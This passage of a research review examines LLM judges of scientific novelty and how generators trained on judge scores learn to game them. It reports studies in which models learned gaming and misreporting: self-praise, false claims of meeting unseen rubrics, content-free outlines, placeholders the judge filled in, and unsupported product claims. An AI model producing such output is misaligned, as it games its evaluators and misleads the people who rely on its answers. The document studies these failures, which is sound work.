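*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) avoids part of the difficulty by testing research questions, which don't yet commit to a method. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Language models reconstructed each question from the paper's contributions and the gaps in earlier work that it addresses. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 50 questions and confirmed that the papers address them.

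Six models then read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they address a gap. GPT-5.5's best question averaged 2.79 for originality, compared with 2.03 for the paper's question. When the judges scored questions separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the paper's in 27.2% of cases. When they saw the questions together, this rose to 49.1%.

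These figures favour the generated questions because they compare the best of five with one other question. A judge who ranked all six at random, without ties, would put a generated question first 83% of the time. The win rates alone are therefore weak evidence that the judges prefer generated questions.

The comparison with experts is more informative. Two experts and the two judges each compared GPT-5.5's best question with the paper's question in 50 cases, considering only how non-obvious each question was.

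| Evaluator | Favoured GPT-5.5's question | Favoured the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

If the judges' own scores determined which of the five questions was best, their figures were still biased toward GPT-5.5. That bias can't explain why the experts leaned the other way, but only the first expert's preference is clear. The second expert's split of 28 to 19 could easily be chance, and the two experts agreed in only 60% of cases.

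#### Asking about narrowness

The experts described many generated questions as narrow and too closely tied to the papers the model had read. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the judges to score how much each question is confined to a single earlier paper, dataset or metric. On the same 50 cases, Gemini rated the paper's question broader than the generated one 82% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 90% of the time. The judges can evidently detect narrowness when the rubric mentions it, but otherwise they don't seem to count it against novelty.

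The narrowness verdicts matched the first expert's novelty verdicts in 72% to 76% of cases, up from 22% to 28% when the judges rated non-obviousness directly. For the second expert, agreement rose from 34–40% to 46–50%. But always choosing the paper's question would have matched the first expert in 78% of cases and the second in 56%. Agreement may therefore have risen because the judges, like the experts, tended to favor the papers' questions, not because they could tell which questions the experts would find obvious.

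A further experiment removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt that Gemini 3.1 Pro used to write questions. The new questions were broader (their average narrowness score fell from 1.00 to 0.47), but the originality score Gemini gave them also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90. The experts still favoured the papers' questions, in 62% and 56% of cases.

### Judges that avoid the verdict "not novel"

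*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, which tests absolute novelty scores. Schopf and Färber built it from 1,381 submissions to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers gave numerical scores for novelty. They averaged the reviewers' scores for each paper and sorted the averages into five bands, from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). A language model condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach. Judges received this summary along with the titles and abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average, so a lack of literature can't fully explain their errors.

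None of the seven models correctly identified any of the 15 ideas in the lowest band of the test set. They mostly gave scores of 3 and 4. The main measure was macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each score and averages the results across the five scores. The best model, GPT-5, got 17.2 out of 100.

Two simple baselines, calculated from the number of test ideas in each band, show how poor this is. Random scoring would give a macro-F1 of about 18.5. Always answering 3 would miss the human score by 0.86 points on average, compared with 0.93 for GPT-5.

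The models' written reasons looked much better than their scores. GPT-5's justifications covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known. Longer justifications are more likely to match those points, and the models often gave more arguments than the reviewers. Still, a model can evidently identify the relevant overlap with earlier work and then give a middling score.

The benchmark may partly explain why judges tend not to answer "not novel". Its rubric defines a score of 1 as meaning that every aspect of the idea already exists. The reviewers never applied that definition, because ideas were placed in the lowest band solely by their average score. A judge that took the rubric literally could reasonably give an idea in that band a 2. The reviewers had also read the full paper and rated its significance along with its novelty.

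#### Reading a score from the model's hidden states

*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark and found the same tendency to give middling scores. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 17.1. Only Gemini 3 Pro correctly gave any idea the lowest score.

They then tried to get a better score from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. The judge first reasons about the idea in words, without giving a number. A small classifier, trained on 1,104 ideas with known scores, then predicts the novelty band from the hidden state at the end of this reasoning. The system inserts the description of that band into the judge's text, and the judge writes a justification to match.

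Across nine open models, this method gave macro-F1 scores from 20.0 to 25.2, an average relative gain of 22.30% over the best rival method for each model. These scores are only slightly better than random guessing, and three of the models, all from the Qwen3 family, still never correctly identified an idea in the lowest band.

Schopf and colleagues conclude that models form a more accurate belief about novelty while reasoning than they express in their scores, but their measurements give only mixed support. For GPT-OSS-20B, a classifier that read the model's hidden state reached 22.7 at the start of the reasoning and 22.8 at the end. For Llama 3.1 70B, the reading at the start was slightly better. The classifier may be learning how features of an idea relate to reviewers' scores rather than detecting a judgment that the model made but didn't state.

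### The same ideas under different judging conditions

Novelty verdicts can also change when only the judge's instructions change. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) collected 154 ideas from highly rated ICLR 2026 papers whose reviewers had praised their originality, and paired each with a less original idea from the same research area. In one set of pairs, the less original ideas came from rejected papers whose reviewers had criticised their novelty. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, given only the research area.

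The second set rests on the assumption that every generated idea is less novel than the human idea it is paired with. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, without knowing which ideas were human, and chose the human idea every time. This makes the assumption plausible, although it is only one person's view.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices. A tie counts as half correct, so guessing would give 50%. The standard prompt defines novelty and warns against rewarding trivial combinations of known methods. Each of the last four columns changes one thing about the comparison between human and generated ideas.

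| Judge | Two human ideas, standard prompt | Human and generated, standard prompt | "Which was judged novel?" | "Which is novel?" | Related papers added | Ideas as plain plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.2 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 67.9 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 | 82.8 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 88.3 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.0 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 | 64.6 | 64.9 |
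| GPT-5.2 | 85.4 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 | 76.3 | 81.8 |

Every judge was more accurate with the prompt "Which was judged novel?", which states that conference reviewers found exactly one of the two ideas novel. Without the mention of reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.8% to below chance. Its verdicts differed between these two prompts on 55.8% of the pairs, so at least one prompt gave the wrong answer on each of those pairs, whether or not the labels are right. It is unclear why mentioning reviewers matters so much. It may lead the judge to pick the idea that resembles an accepted paper, which would help here because the right answer is always an accepted paper.

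GPT-5.4 lost only about 7 points from the same change of prompt when it judged two human ideas. A developer who tested the judge only on human papers would have thought it fairly robust to this change.

In pointwise judging, removing the warnings against trivial novelty lowered macro-F1 on human ideas by 6.7 points for Opus 4.6 but raised it by 10.0 for GPT-5.4. Pairwise judging was more stable than pointwise judging on human ideas, but not when one idea in each pair was AI-generated.

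#### Why related papers help so little

Giving judges five related abstracts to supply missing literature clearly helped only two of the six on the generated pairs. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which adding the abstracts changed GPT-5.4's verdict from right to wrong when it judged ideas one at a time. Some original ideas lost credit because the judge matched each component to a different paper and dismissed the combination. Some unoriginal ideas gained credit because none of the five papers covered them completely, although the judge had identified them as mixes of known parts before it was given the abstracts.

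A stronger search didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited searches, reached a macro-F1 of 78 on single ideas. Opus 4.6, with the standard five abstracts, scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost. Both methods excluded work published after March 2025, about six months before the submission deadline, to keep judges from finding the papers under test. They could therefore miss recent work that had anticipated an idea.

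#### Comparing two generators

Unstable verdicts matter most when developers use them to claim that one system has better ideas than another. When Sonnet 4.5 compared ideas from Opus 4.5 with its own, it favoured the Opus idea in 38.3% of pairs under the standard prompt and in 66.9% when the prompt mentioned reviewers. Across judges, between 13.0% and 56.5% of verdicts changed when the prompt did. A reported gain in novelty therefore needs to hold under several reasonable prompts.

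### Is promotional wording the cause?

These errors don't show that judges are misled by ideas that sound new, because neither comparison isolates framing. The generated and human ideas differ in content as well as wording, and the changes that most affected Sternlicht and colleagues' results were to the judge's instructions, not to the ideas.

The proposed explanations also differ. The experts who compared questions for RQ-Bench noticed that many generated ones imitate the form of a research gap, and Sinhahajari and colleagues suggest that judges may reward this language. *HindSight* (2026) reports that judges' novelty scores correlate negatively with ideas' later impact, and attributes this to "novelty of framing" in ambitious, broadly stated ideas. But in RQ-Bench, Gemini's novelty scores fell when the questions became broader. Both patterns could exist in different kinds of text, but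 neither study tests whether rewording a fixed idea changes its score.

Judges don't always favour generated text. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) compares researchers' actual next version of an idea with one that a model wrote from the same starting point. A judge that saw only the text rated the researchers' version as more novel in 19 pairs and the model's in 3. A general preference for the way models write would have produced the opposite result.

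The conversion to plain plans in the table above tests the effect of wording more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote every idea as a purpose and a mechanism, in plain language and without phrases such as "we propose". Accuracy fell by about 5 or 6 points for the three Claude judges and hardly changed for the GPT judges. It should have risen if promotional wording had made the generated ideas look more novel than they were. RINoBench provides similar evidence, because its ideas share one format and the judges still do badly.

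This makes promotional wording an unlikely explanation for most of the errors, but it doesn't rule out an effect. The conversion also removed wording from the human ideas and may have removed details that made them original. Before any judging, Opus 4.6 had deleted results and claims of superiority from the human abstracts, which removed some of their promotional wording.

Judges may also miss much of the substance. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) made 42 changes across six grant proposals and their funders' notices to test whether three review systems would notice them. The systems identified only 21.2% of the changes. The sample is small, but a reviewer that overlooks changes to the plan will misjudge ideas even when they are neutrally worded.

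*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes how judges respond to restyled versions of the same research ideas. Two annotators compared 320 originals with their restyled versions to check that the research question, method and contribution were the same and that the differences were mainly stylistic. The title sums up the conclusion, and this design tests the effect of wording much better than a comparison of different ideas would. But style includes structure and level of detail as well as self-praise, so a general effect of style doesn't show that claims of novelty cause it.

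No one seems to have run the more direct test proposed earlier on short ideas, presenting each idea with and without a claim that it is new. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) identifies such claims with a list of 282 three-word phrases. An association in ordinary abstracts wouldn't show that the claims raise the scores, but a similar list could help a tester find the sentences to remove.

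Firmer wording about novelty raised scores for full papers. The effect could be larger for short ideas, which have no results to compare with the claim, or smaller, because a short proposal has fewer sentences in which to claim novelty.

### How firm is the human standard?

All of these benchmarks depend on human opinions, which also vary. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate an idea from a recent paper close to their own field, then rate it again, typically after about three weeks, without knowing that it would reappear. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between the two occasions, the reliability of their ratings was 0.59 for overall quality, 0.60 for originality and 0.28 for clarity. One person's rating of overall quality, given out of ten, had to change by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded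 ordinary variation.

One expert's rating of one idea is therefore a poor test of a judge. Averages over many ideas or raters are steadier, so the experts' overall preferences in RQ-Bench are more informative than their verdict on any one question.

Benchmarks can reduce this noise by leaving out disputed cases, but their results then apply mainly to ideas that people agree on. Schopf and Färber removed about 45% of the submissions they collected because reviewers' scores differed too much. Sternlicht and colleagues kept only human ideas from the top and bottom of the ratings. Judges probably agree with people even less on the ideas in between.

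Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. They read papers in which the authors argued for the novelty of their work, and those arguments may have influenced their ratings. A judge that responded to the same wording would then look more accurate than it is. Comparing matched versions of an idea avoids this problem because it needs no human ratings.

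## What generators learn when a judge's score trains them

In the experiments described so far, people or rewriting models supplied the persuasive wording, and the generator stayed the same. When a developer trains a generator on a judge's scores, the generator has to produce such wording by chance before the scores can determine whether it becomes more frequent.

### How an unrequested habit becomes common

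In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a program samples several answers to the same question from the generator. A judge decides which criteria each answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of those criteria:

R = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and gⱼ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Some rubrics also have criteria with negative weights, which lower the reward when an answer has a particular fault.

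Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In its simplest form, GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward. It then adjusts the generator's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

Suppose seven of eight answers each receive a reward of 0.5. The eighth has the same content plus a sentence claiming that it covers every required point. The judge credits it with one more criterion, raising its reward to 0.7. The group average is 0.525, so the eighth answer is 0.175 above average and the others are 0.025 below. The update makes the whole eighth answer more likely, including the claim, because the reward applies to the entire answer rather than to individual sentences.

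One answer that scores well by chance changes the generator's weights little. Over thousands of answers, the effects of wording that doesn't influence the judge roughly cancel out, because it appears about equally often in answers that score above and below average, while the effects of wording that raises the score accumulate. This can happen even if no prompt asks for self-praise and the generator has no information about the judge.

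How common a habit is at the start strongly affects how soon it becomes widespread. If each update multiplied the odds of a self-praising answer by 1.02, a habit that began in one answer in 1,000 would take about 240 updates to reach one in ten, and only about 110 more to reach one in two. Someone who occasionally read a few sample answers would probably see nothing unusual for most of the first 240 updates. Real growth is less regular, but the example shows why a habit can seem to appear suddenly, and why anything that makes it more common at the start can cause it to spread hundreds of updates sooner.

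### Training with a built-in bonus for self-praise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training would find and exploit a known flaw in the reward. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from a judge that applies the rubric, and b is 1 if another judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The generator, Qwen3-4B, could learn about the bonus only through its rewards. Separate runs rewarded self-praise, particular words, a fixed format and a well-wishing tone. Each bonus had one run on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and one on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics.

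The generator learned to praise its own answers on both sets of tasks. The training reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off, which is reward hacking. The table shows how the trained models scored on a test close to their training tasks. IFBench tests instruction following.

| Training | HealthBench score after training on HealthBench | IFBench score after training on VerInstruct |
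|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean score only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for tone | 43.2 | no exploitation |
| Bonus for format | no exploitation | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Self-praise did the most damage on both tests and left the model worse than before training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the results are similar on two quite different kinds of task.

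Scores from another language-model judge didn't reliably reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of answers to general questions, the VerInstruct model trained to praise itself scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that some habits learned in training match the Arena-Hard judge's preferences. Of the HealthBench models, however, the self-praising one scored lower, at 8.5 compared with 10.6 for the one trained without a bonus.

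The bonus for self-praise was also much larger than the framing effects measured on research papers. It was worth half the full range of the clean score, while those effects were mostly around half a point on a ten-point scale, or about a twentieth of the range. In the runs that rewarded particular words on HealthBench, exploitation began later when the bonus was smaller, at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3. A much smaller bonus might take far longer to exploit, or might never outweigh the noise in the scores. The experimenters did not vary the size of the self-praise bonus.

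#### Why training finds some biases sooner

Exploitation of self-praise began much later than that of most other features. Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the differences with an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation was visible:

odds ratio = (odds of the feature among good answers) / (odds of the feature among other answers)

A good answer is one with a clean score above 0.5. Suppose 5 of 100 good answers and 9 of 100 other answers contain self-praise. The odds are 5/95 and 9/91, so the odds ratio is about 0.53. A ratio below 1 means the feature is less common in good answers than in the rest.

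| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |

On each set of tasks, features with a lower ratio took longer to exploit. The proposed reason is that training on the clean score already makes good answers more likely, so features that often appear in good answers become more common even before the bonus has much effect. Features that appear mostly in poor answers don't get this early increase, because training makes those answers less likely.

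This account is plausible, but six runs are too few to establish it, and the odds ratio ignores how often a feature occurs. If a feature appears in 2 of 1,000 good answers and 4 of 1,000 others, the ratio is about 0.5. The ratio is also about 0.5 for a feature in 20 of 100 good answers and 33 of 100 others, although that feature would come up far more often in training. Frequency matters, and Wang, Hao and colleagues themselves suggest rarity as the reason two of the eight runs showed no exploitation. Self-praise may have been slow to spread partly because few early answers contained it.

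Once a feature had emerged in training, its spread seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced self-praise in 95% of trials but the required format in only 66%. The format also spread more slowly than the other features after exploitation began.

An idea generator might learn self-praise sooner, because some systems require a novelty rating or a statement of contribution with every idea. Its outputs would then contain claims of quality from the first training step, and training would only have to make them stronger or more frequent. None of the CHERRL runs tests this.

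The experiment shows that a model can learn to praise itself without being asked to, but not that ordinary judges reward self-praise, because the experimenters built that reward in. As evidence that similar problems occur without a built-in bonus, Wang, Hao and colleagues cite failures such as self-praise, flattery and excessive length in several earlier training systems, including the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025).

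### Claims of compliance under an ordinary judge

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that an ordinary judge can reward self-praise during training. The paper compares two warm starts, or ways of preparing a small model for rubric-based reinforcement learning. In both, the larger teacher model had access to the rubric, but the small student model did not.

In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes complete answers and the student learns to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and at each position it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word or word fragment. After either warm start, the student went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The judge marked each criterion as met or not met, without explanation.

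On RubricHub Science, a collection of scientific and technical questions, the two recipes produced very different writing habits. The experimenters searched the answers for mentions of a rubric and for statements about the answer's own correctness, structure, length or numerical content. They then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers, giving no credit for bare claims and quoting supporting text for each content criterion. The table gives the results after 600 steps of reinforcement learning.

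| Measure | After fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | After distillation on the student's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged for claims of compliance or correctness | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

One question required a derivation in statistical physics. The fine-tuned student wrote that its answer contained a full derivation, was several thousand words long and met the rubric, which the student had never seen. The judge gave this answer the maximum score. The other student wrote out explicit formulas and scored 0.648.

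#### What the regrading measures

The stricter grading removed more than half of the first recipe's score. The average score fell by 0.426 across all 4,096 answers, but only the 3,082 flagged answers could change, so their scores fell by about 0.57 on average.

The second recipe's average score could fall by at most 0.017, because only 1.7% of its answers were regraded and the rest kept their original scores. The stable score therefore mostly shows that the search found few claims, and the unflagged answers might still score lower under stricter grading. Regrading a random sample of them would test this and show how much scores fall simply because the judge has to find supporting text.

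In a separate comparison on held-out questions, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer under rules that allowed no credit for unsupported claims. With the smaller student (3 billion parameters), the fine-tuning recipe scored 0.682 and the distillation recipe 0.735. With the larger student (7 billion), the scores were 0.815 and 0.829. Distillation still did better, but by much less than in the regrading. These results don't contradict the regrading, because the judge and the questions were different, but they are a reason not to treat 0.404 as a general measure of the fine-tuning recipe's quality.

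High scores can also make such a habit hard to unlearn. At step 600, the judge gave full credit to all eight of the fine-tuned student's answers on 41.2% of the questions. When every answer in a group has the same rubric score, comparing those scores does not train the generator to replace a claim with the missing content.

#### Did the warm start introduce the habit?

During fine-tuning, the teacher was instructed to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, points or scoring. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that its answers may still have contained claims of compliance alongside real content. The student would have learned to copy those claims, and reinforcement learning would then have made them more common because the judge credited them. In terms of the earlier example, the warm start would have raised the starting frequency.

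Distillation would be less likely to pass on the habit of claiming compliance because the student never learns to reproduce the teacher's complete answers. If the student hasn't started to write such a claim, the teacher mostly supplies probabilities for continuing the substance of the answer.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it. A direct test would be to count the claims in the teacher's answers, remove them, and repeat the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The comparison of flagged claims also covers only the two warm starts, so it doesn't show how often the habit arises in reinforcement learning without either warm start.

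Another run suggests that the teacher's instructions affect the kind of reward hacking more than whether it happens. This time, the teacher was told to write a complete answer using the rubric, with no mention of maximising a score. After the student was fine-tuned on these answers and trained with 896 steps of reinforcement learning, many of its outputs were outlines of what to explain, without the explanations themselves. The judge gave full marks to one outline, for a question about solid-state drives, that included instructions to give an explanation and a numerical example but contained neither.

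A simple rule flagged 42.6% of this student's answers as outlines. When regrading required the content to be present, the average score fell from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice, but the large drop suggests that many of the outlines lacked content. In both runs, the judge appears to have given credit to answers that mentioned the required content without providing it. Better instructions for the teacher may therefore change the wording the student learns without removing the weakness in the judge that it exploits.

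Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to showing a model drift toward self-praise without instruction. Nobody prompted for claims of compliance or designed the judge to reward them. But the teacher was told to maximise the score, and the tasks were science questions whose answers could be checked against specific criteria. A false claim of novelty may be harder to catch than a missing derivation, which is easy to identify on a second reading.

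### Errors that don't depend on self-praise

Generators can learn to exploit a judge's other mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the answers against the same rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, the experimenters calculated what share of the generator's newly credited criteria all three stronger judges rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

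A better training judge reduced the problem. When GPT-OSS-120B gave the rewards, the stronger judges rejected 15% to 21% of new credit on medical questions and 19% to 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the better judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

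The same study suggests why claims of compliance may have worked so well in the science training. For 31.0% of all criteria in a sample of science questions, the judge Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit when a majority of three stronger judges found that the answer didn't meet the criterion. The figure was 19.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Wang, Shi and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a different model from the same family as Qwen3-30B-A3B. It may be more accurate than that model, but they also note that a more capable judge might provide more reliable rewards.

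Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36.0%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. In the other 29.4%, it matched the answer to the criterion too loosely, for example by accepting a related topic in place of the specific claim. The proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for the weak and the strong judge.

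The answers may have contained self-praise even though it is not one of the categories, because the categories describe the judge's mistakes rather than the wording that led to them. For example, an answer that claimed to give a reason but never gave it could count as unstated content. Searching the same answers for claims of compliance would show whether they contained self-praise.

A judge that applies a rubric accurately can still reward the wrong changes if the rubric leaves something out. After training with the stronger judge, evaluators that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while evaluators without it preferred the original model's. Training had mainly improved completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria based only on whether something was present tended to go with longer answers containing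 more claims, though they describe this link as correlational.

These results are strong evidence that generators trained with ordinary judges can learn to hack the reward without being told to, but weaker evidence about promotional wording. They do suggest that when a rubric gives credit for explaining a proposal's novelty, an idea generator can earn that credit with a longer explanation even if the method isn't new.

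### An idea generator that left out the idea

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to generate research ideas. The generator received a research question from a conference paper and proposed a method. The judge saw the question, the proposal and a summary of the paper's idea. It gave a reward of 1 if the proposal matched the core of the paper's method and 0 if it didn't. The experimenters chose this comparison because language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty.

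During training, the generator started to output a short placeholder instead of an idea. The judge, which had the paper's summary as a guide, wrote the missing idea in its own reasoning. It then compared this idea with the summary, found a close match and gave the generator a reward of 1.

The placeholder worked without self-praise or argument because the judge filled in the missing content before assessing the text. A judge that is given the expected answer can fill in much more than an ordinary vague passage leaves out.

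Other exploits were more like ordinary presentation problems. Some outputs were far too long, some were very specific but irrelevant to the question, and some were vague or generic. The experimenters found these examples by reading outputs during training, so the examples show which kinds of failure occurred but not how much each one raised the reward.

#### A stricter judge and its cost

Salimi and colleagues tested more than 50 ways of prompting the judge, each on 177 proposals that seven experts had labelled. Their final design uses three copies of GPT-OSS-120B with different instructions. Two act as analysts and debate whether the methods match, and the third acts as an evaluator and decides.

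| Judge | Precision: share of accepted proposals that really matched | Recall: share of matching proposals accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The final judge made no false acceptances on this set, but it rejected 70% of the proposals that did match. The experimenters chose this tradeoff deliberately. They argue that missing a good idea harms training less than rewarding a bad one, because training can teach the generator to repeat what the judge wrongly accepted.

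The perfect precision is less certain than it looks. The published rates imply that about 56 of the 177 proposals were true matches and that the final judge accepted only about 17 of them. With no errors in 17 acceptances, the true error rate could still be as high as 16%. The experimenters also compared many designs on the same 177 proposals, so the chosen design may suit that set partly by chance. Training a generator against the new judge may also expose weaknesses that the earlier outputs didn't reveal.

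Human ratings give some independent evidence that the trained generator had improved. Experts rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale from 1 to 5. After training, the average score rose from 2.83 to 3.43 for novelty and from 2.93 to 3.38 for effectiveness, but fell slightly for feasibility, from 3.29 to 3.13. However, the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and selected one as the most novel, so part of the gain may come from that selection and not from training.

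This experiment is the closest to idea generation in subject but not in reward. The judge compares each proposal with a known paper, so claiming to be new has little obvious benefit. Such a claim could more easily raise the score if the judge rated novelty directly. None of the experiments in this section trains an idea generator on direct novelty ratings and also counts its claims of novelty.

### Misleading descriptions despite instructions to be truthful

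A developer might try to keep a generator's writing from becoming more promotional by telling it not to exaggerate. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a similar instruction with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The prompts told the models to stay truthful and keep to the source material, while the training favoured messages that a simulated audience preferred.

For the sales task, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each read descriptions of electronic products and wrote two pitches per product. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who each commented on the two pitches and chose one. The experimenters then fine-tuned each model on the majority's choice. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked pitches for 1,024 new products against the product descriptions for misrepresentation.

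| Model | Misrepresentation before training | After training on preferred pitches | After training on preferred pitches and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

In one example, the product description for a watch case didn't name its material, and neither did the model's pitch before training. After training with comments, the pitch described the case as silicone, which is a false or unsupported description rather than self-praise.

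The relative increases reach 57%, but the absolute increases are small. For Qwen, the largest increase is about 5 more misleading pitches per 1,024 products. The experimenters ran the check for misrepresentation three times and the results varied little, but this doesn't show how much they would vary if the model were trained again. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

In the sales results, larger increases in misrepresentation also didn't consistently come with more wins. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation after training on preferred pitches, but those pitches won only 50.08% of comparisons with the original model's. Llama's won 56.26%, with a much smaller increase in misrepresentation. After Llama was trained with comments, people chose its pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

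The changes were larger in the other tasks, but not always in the same direction. After training with comments, the share of election messages containing disinformation rose from 5.70% to 7.23% for Qwen and from 5.08% to 6.41% for Llama. For social media posts about news articles, Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training on audience feedback therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, even when it makes the messages more popular.

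The setup resembles idea generation in that the audience chooses between descriptions without testing what they describe. A generator that adds an unsupported property to a product could also add one to a research method. However, sales pitches and campaign messages are meant to persuade, so a drift toward stronger claims is less surprising there than in a research proposal. The experiment provides better evidence about the instruction to be truthful, which didn't reliably prevent false claims from increasing. A developer therefore still has to compare the trained generator's descriptions with the work itself.

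## Idea and environment loops that select or revise without training

Loops that only select or revise texts do not change the generator's weights, so persuasive or self-promotional wording can spread only through the texts that are kept and what the generator reads next.

### What selection does to framing

Take the earlier model, in which a score is the sum of quality, a framing effect and noise. Suppose a loop writes ten ideas and keeps the one with the highest score. With invented numbers, let the three parts vary independently and normally between ideas, with standard deviations of 1 for quality, 0.5 for framing and 0.5 for noise. The variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so its standard deviation is about 1.22. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and each part contributes to that lead in proportion to its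 variance:

average gain in a part = 1.54 × variance of the part / standard deviation of the score

The table compares this case with one in which the ideas differ much less in quality.

| Average gain of the selected idea | Quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 | Quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| In quality | 1.26 | 0.18 |
| In framing | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| In noise | 0.31 | 0.50 |
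| In score | 1.88 | 1.18 |
| In quality, if the judge made no errors | 1.54 | 0.46 |

Selection mostly works when the ideas vary widely in quality. The selected idea is then much better than average, and its wording appeals to this judge only slightly more than average. When the ideas are nearly equal in quality, selection still raises the score by more than a point, but only 15% of that increase comes from better quality. Ideas could become this close in quality late in a loop, after earlier rounds have removed the weak ones, or whenever a generator writes ten variations on one plan.

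The ratio of the quality gain to the framing gain depends only on the ratio of their variances. A batch of a hundred instead of ten raises both gains by about 63%. Averaging many judgments of each idea removes the noise, but in the narrow case it raises the framing gain from 0.50 to 0.66 and the quality gain only from 0.18 to 0.24.

The results also depend on the assumption that quality and framing are independent. If weak ideas tend to come with stronger claims, selecting for quality favors ideas with weaker claims. In the wide case, a correlation of −0.5 between quality and framing reduces the framing gain to zero and the quality gain to 1.15.

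### What the next round inherits

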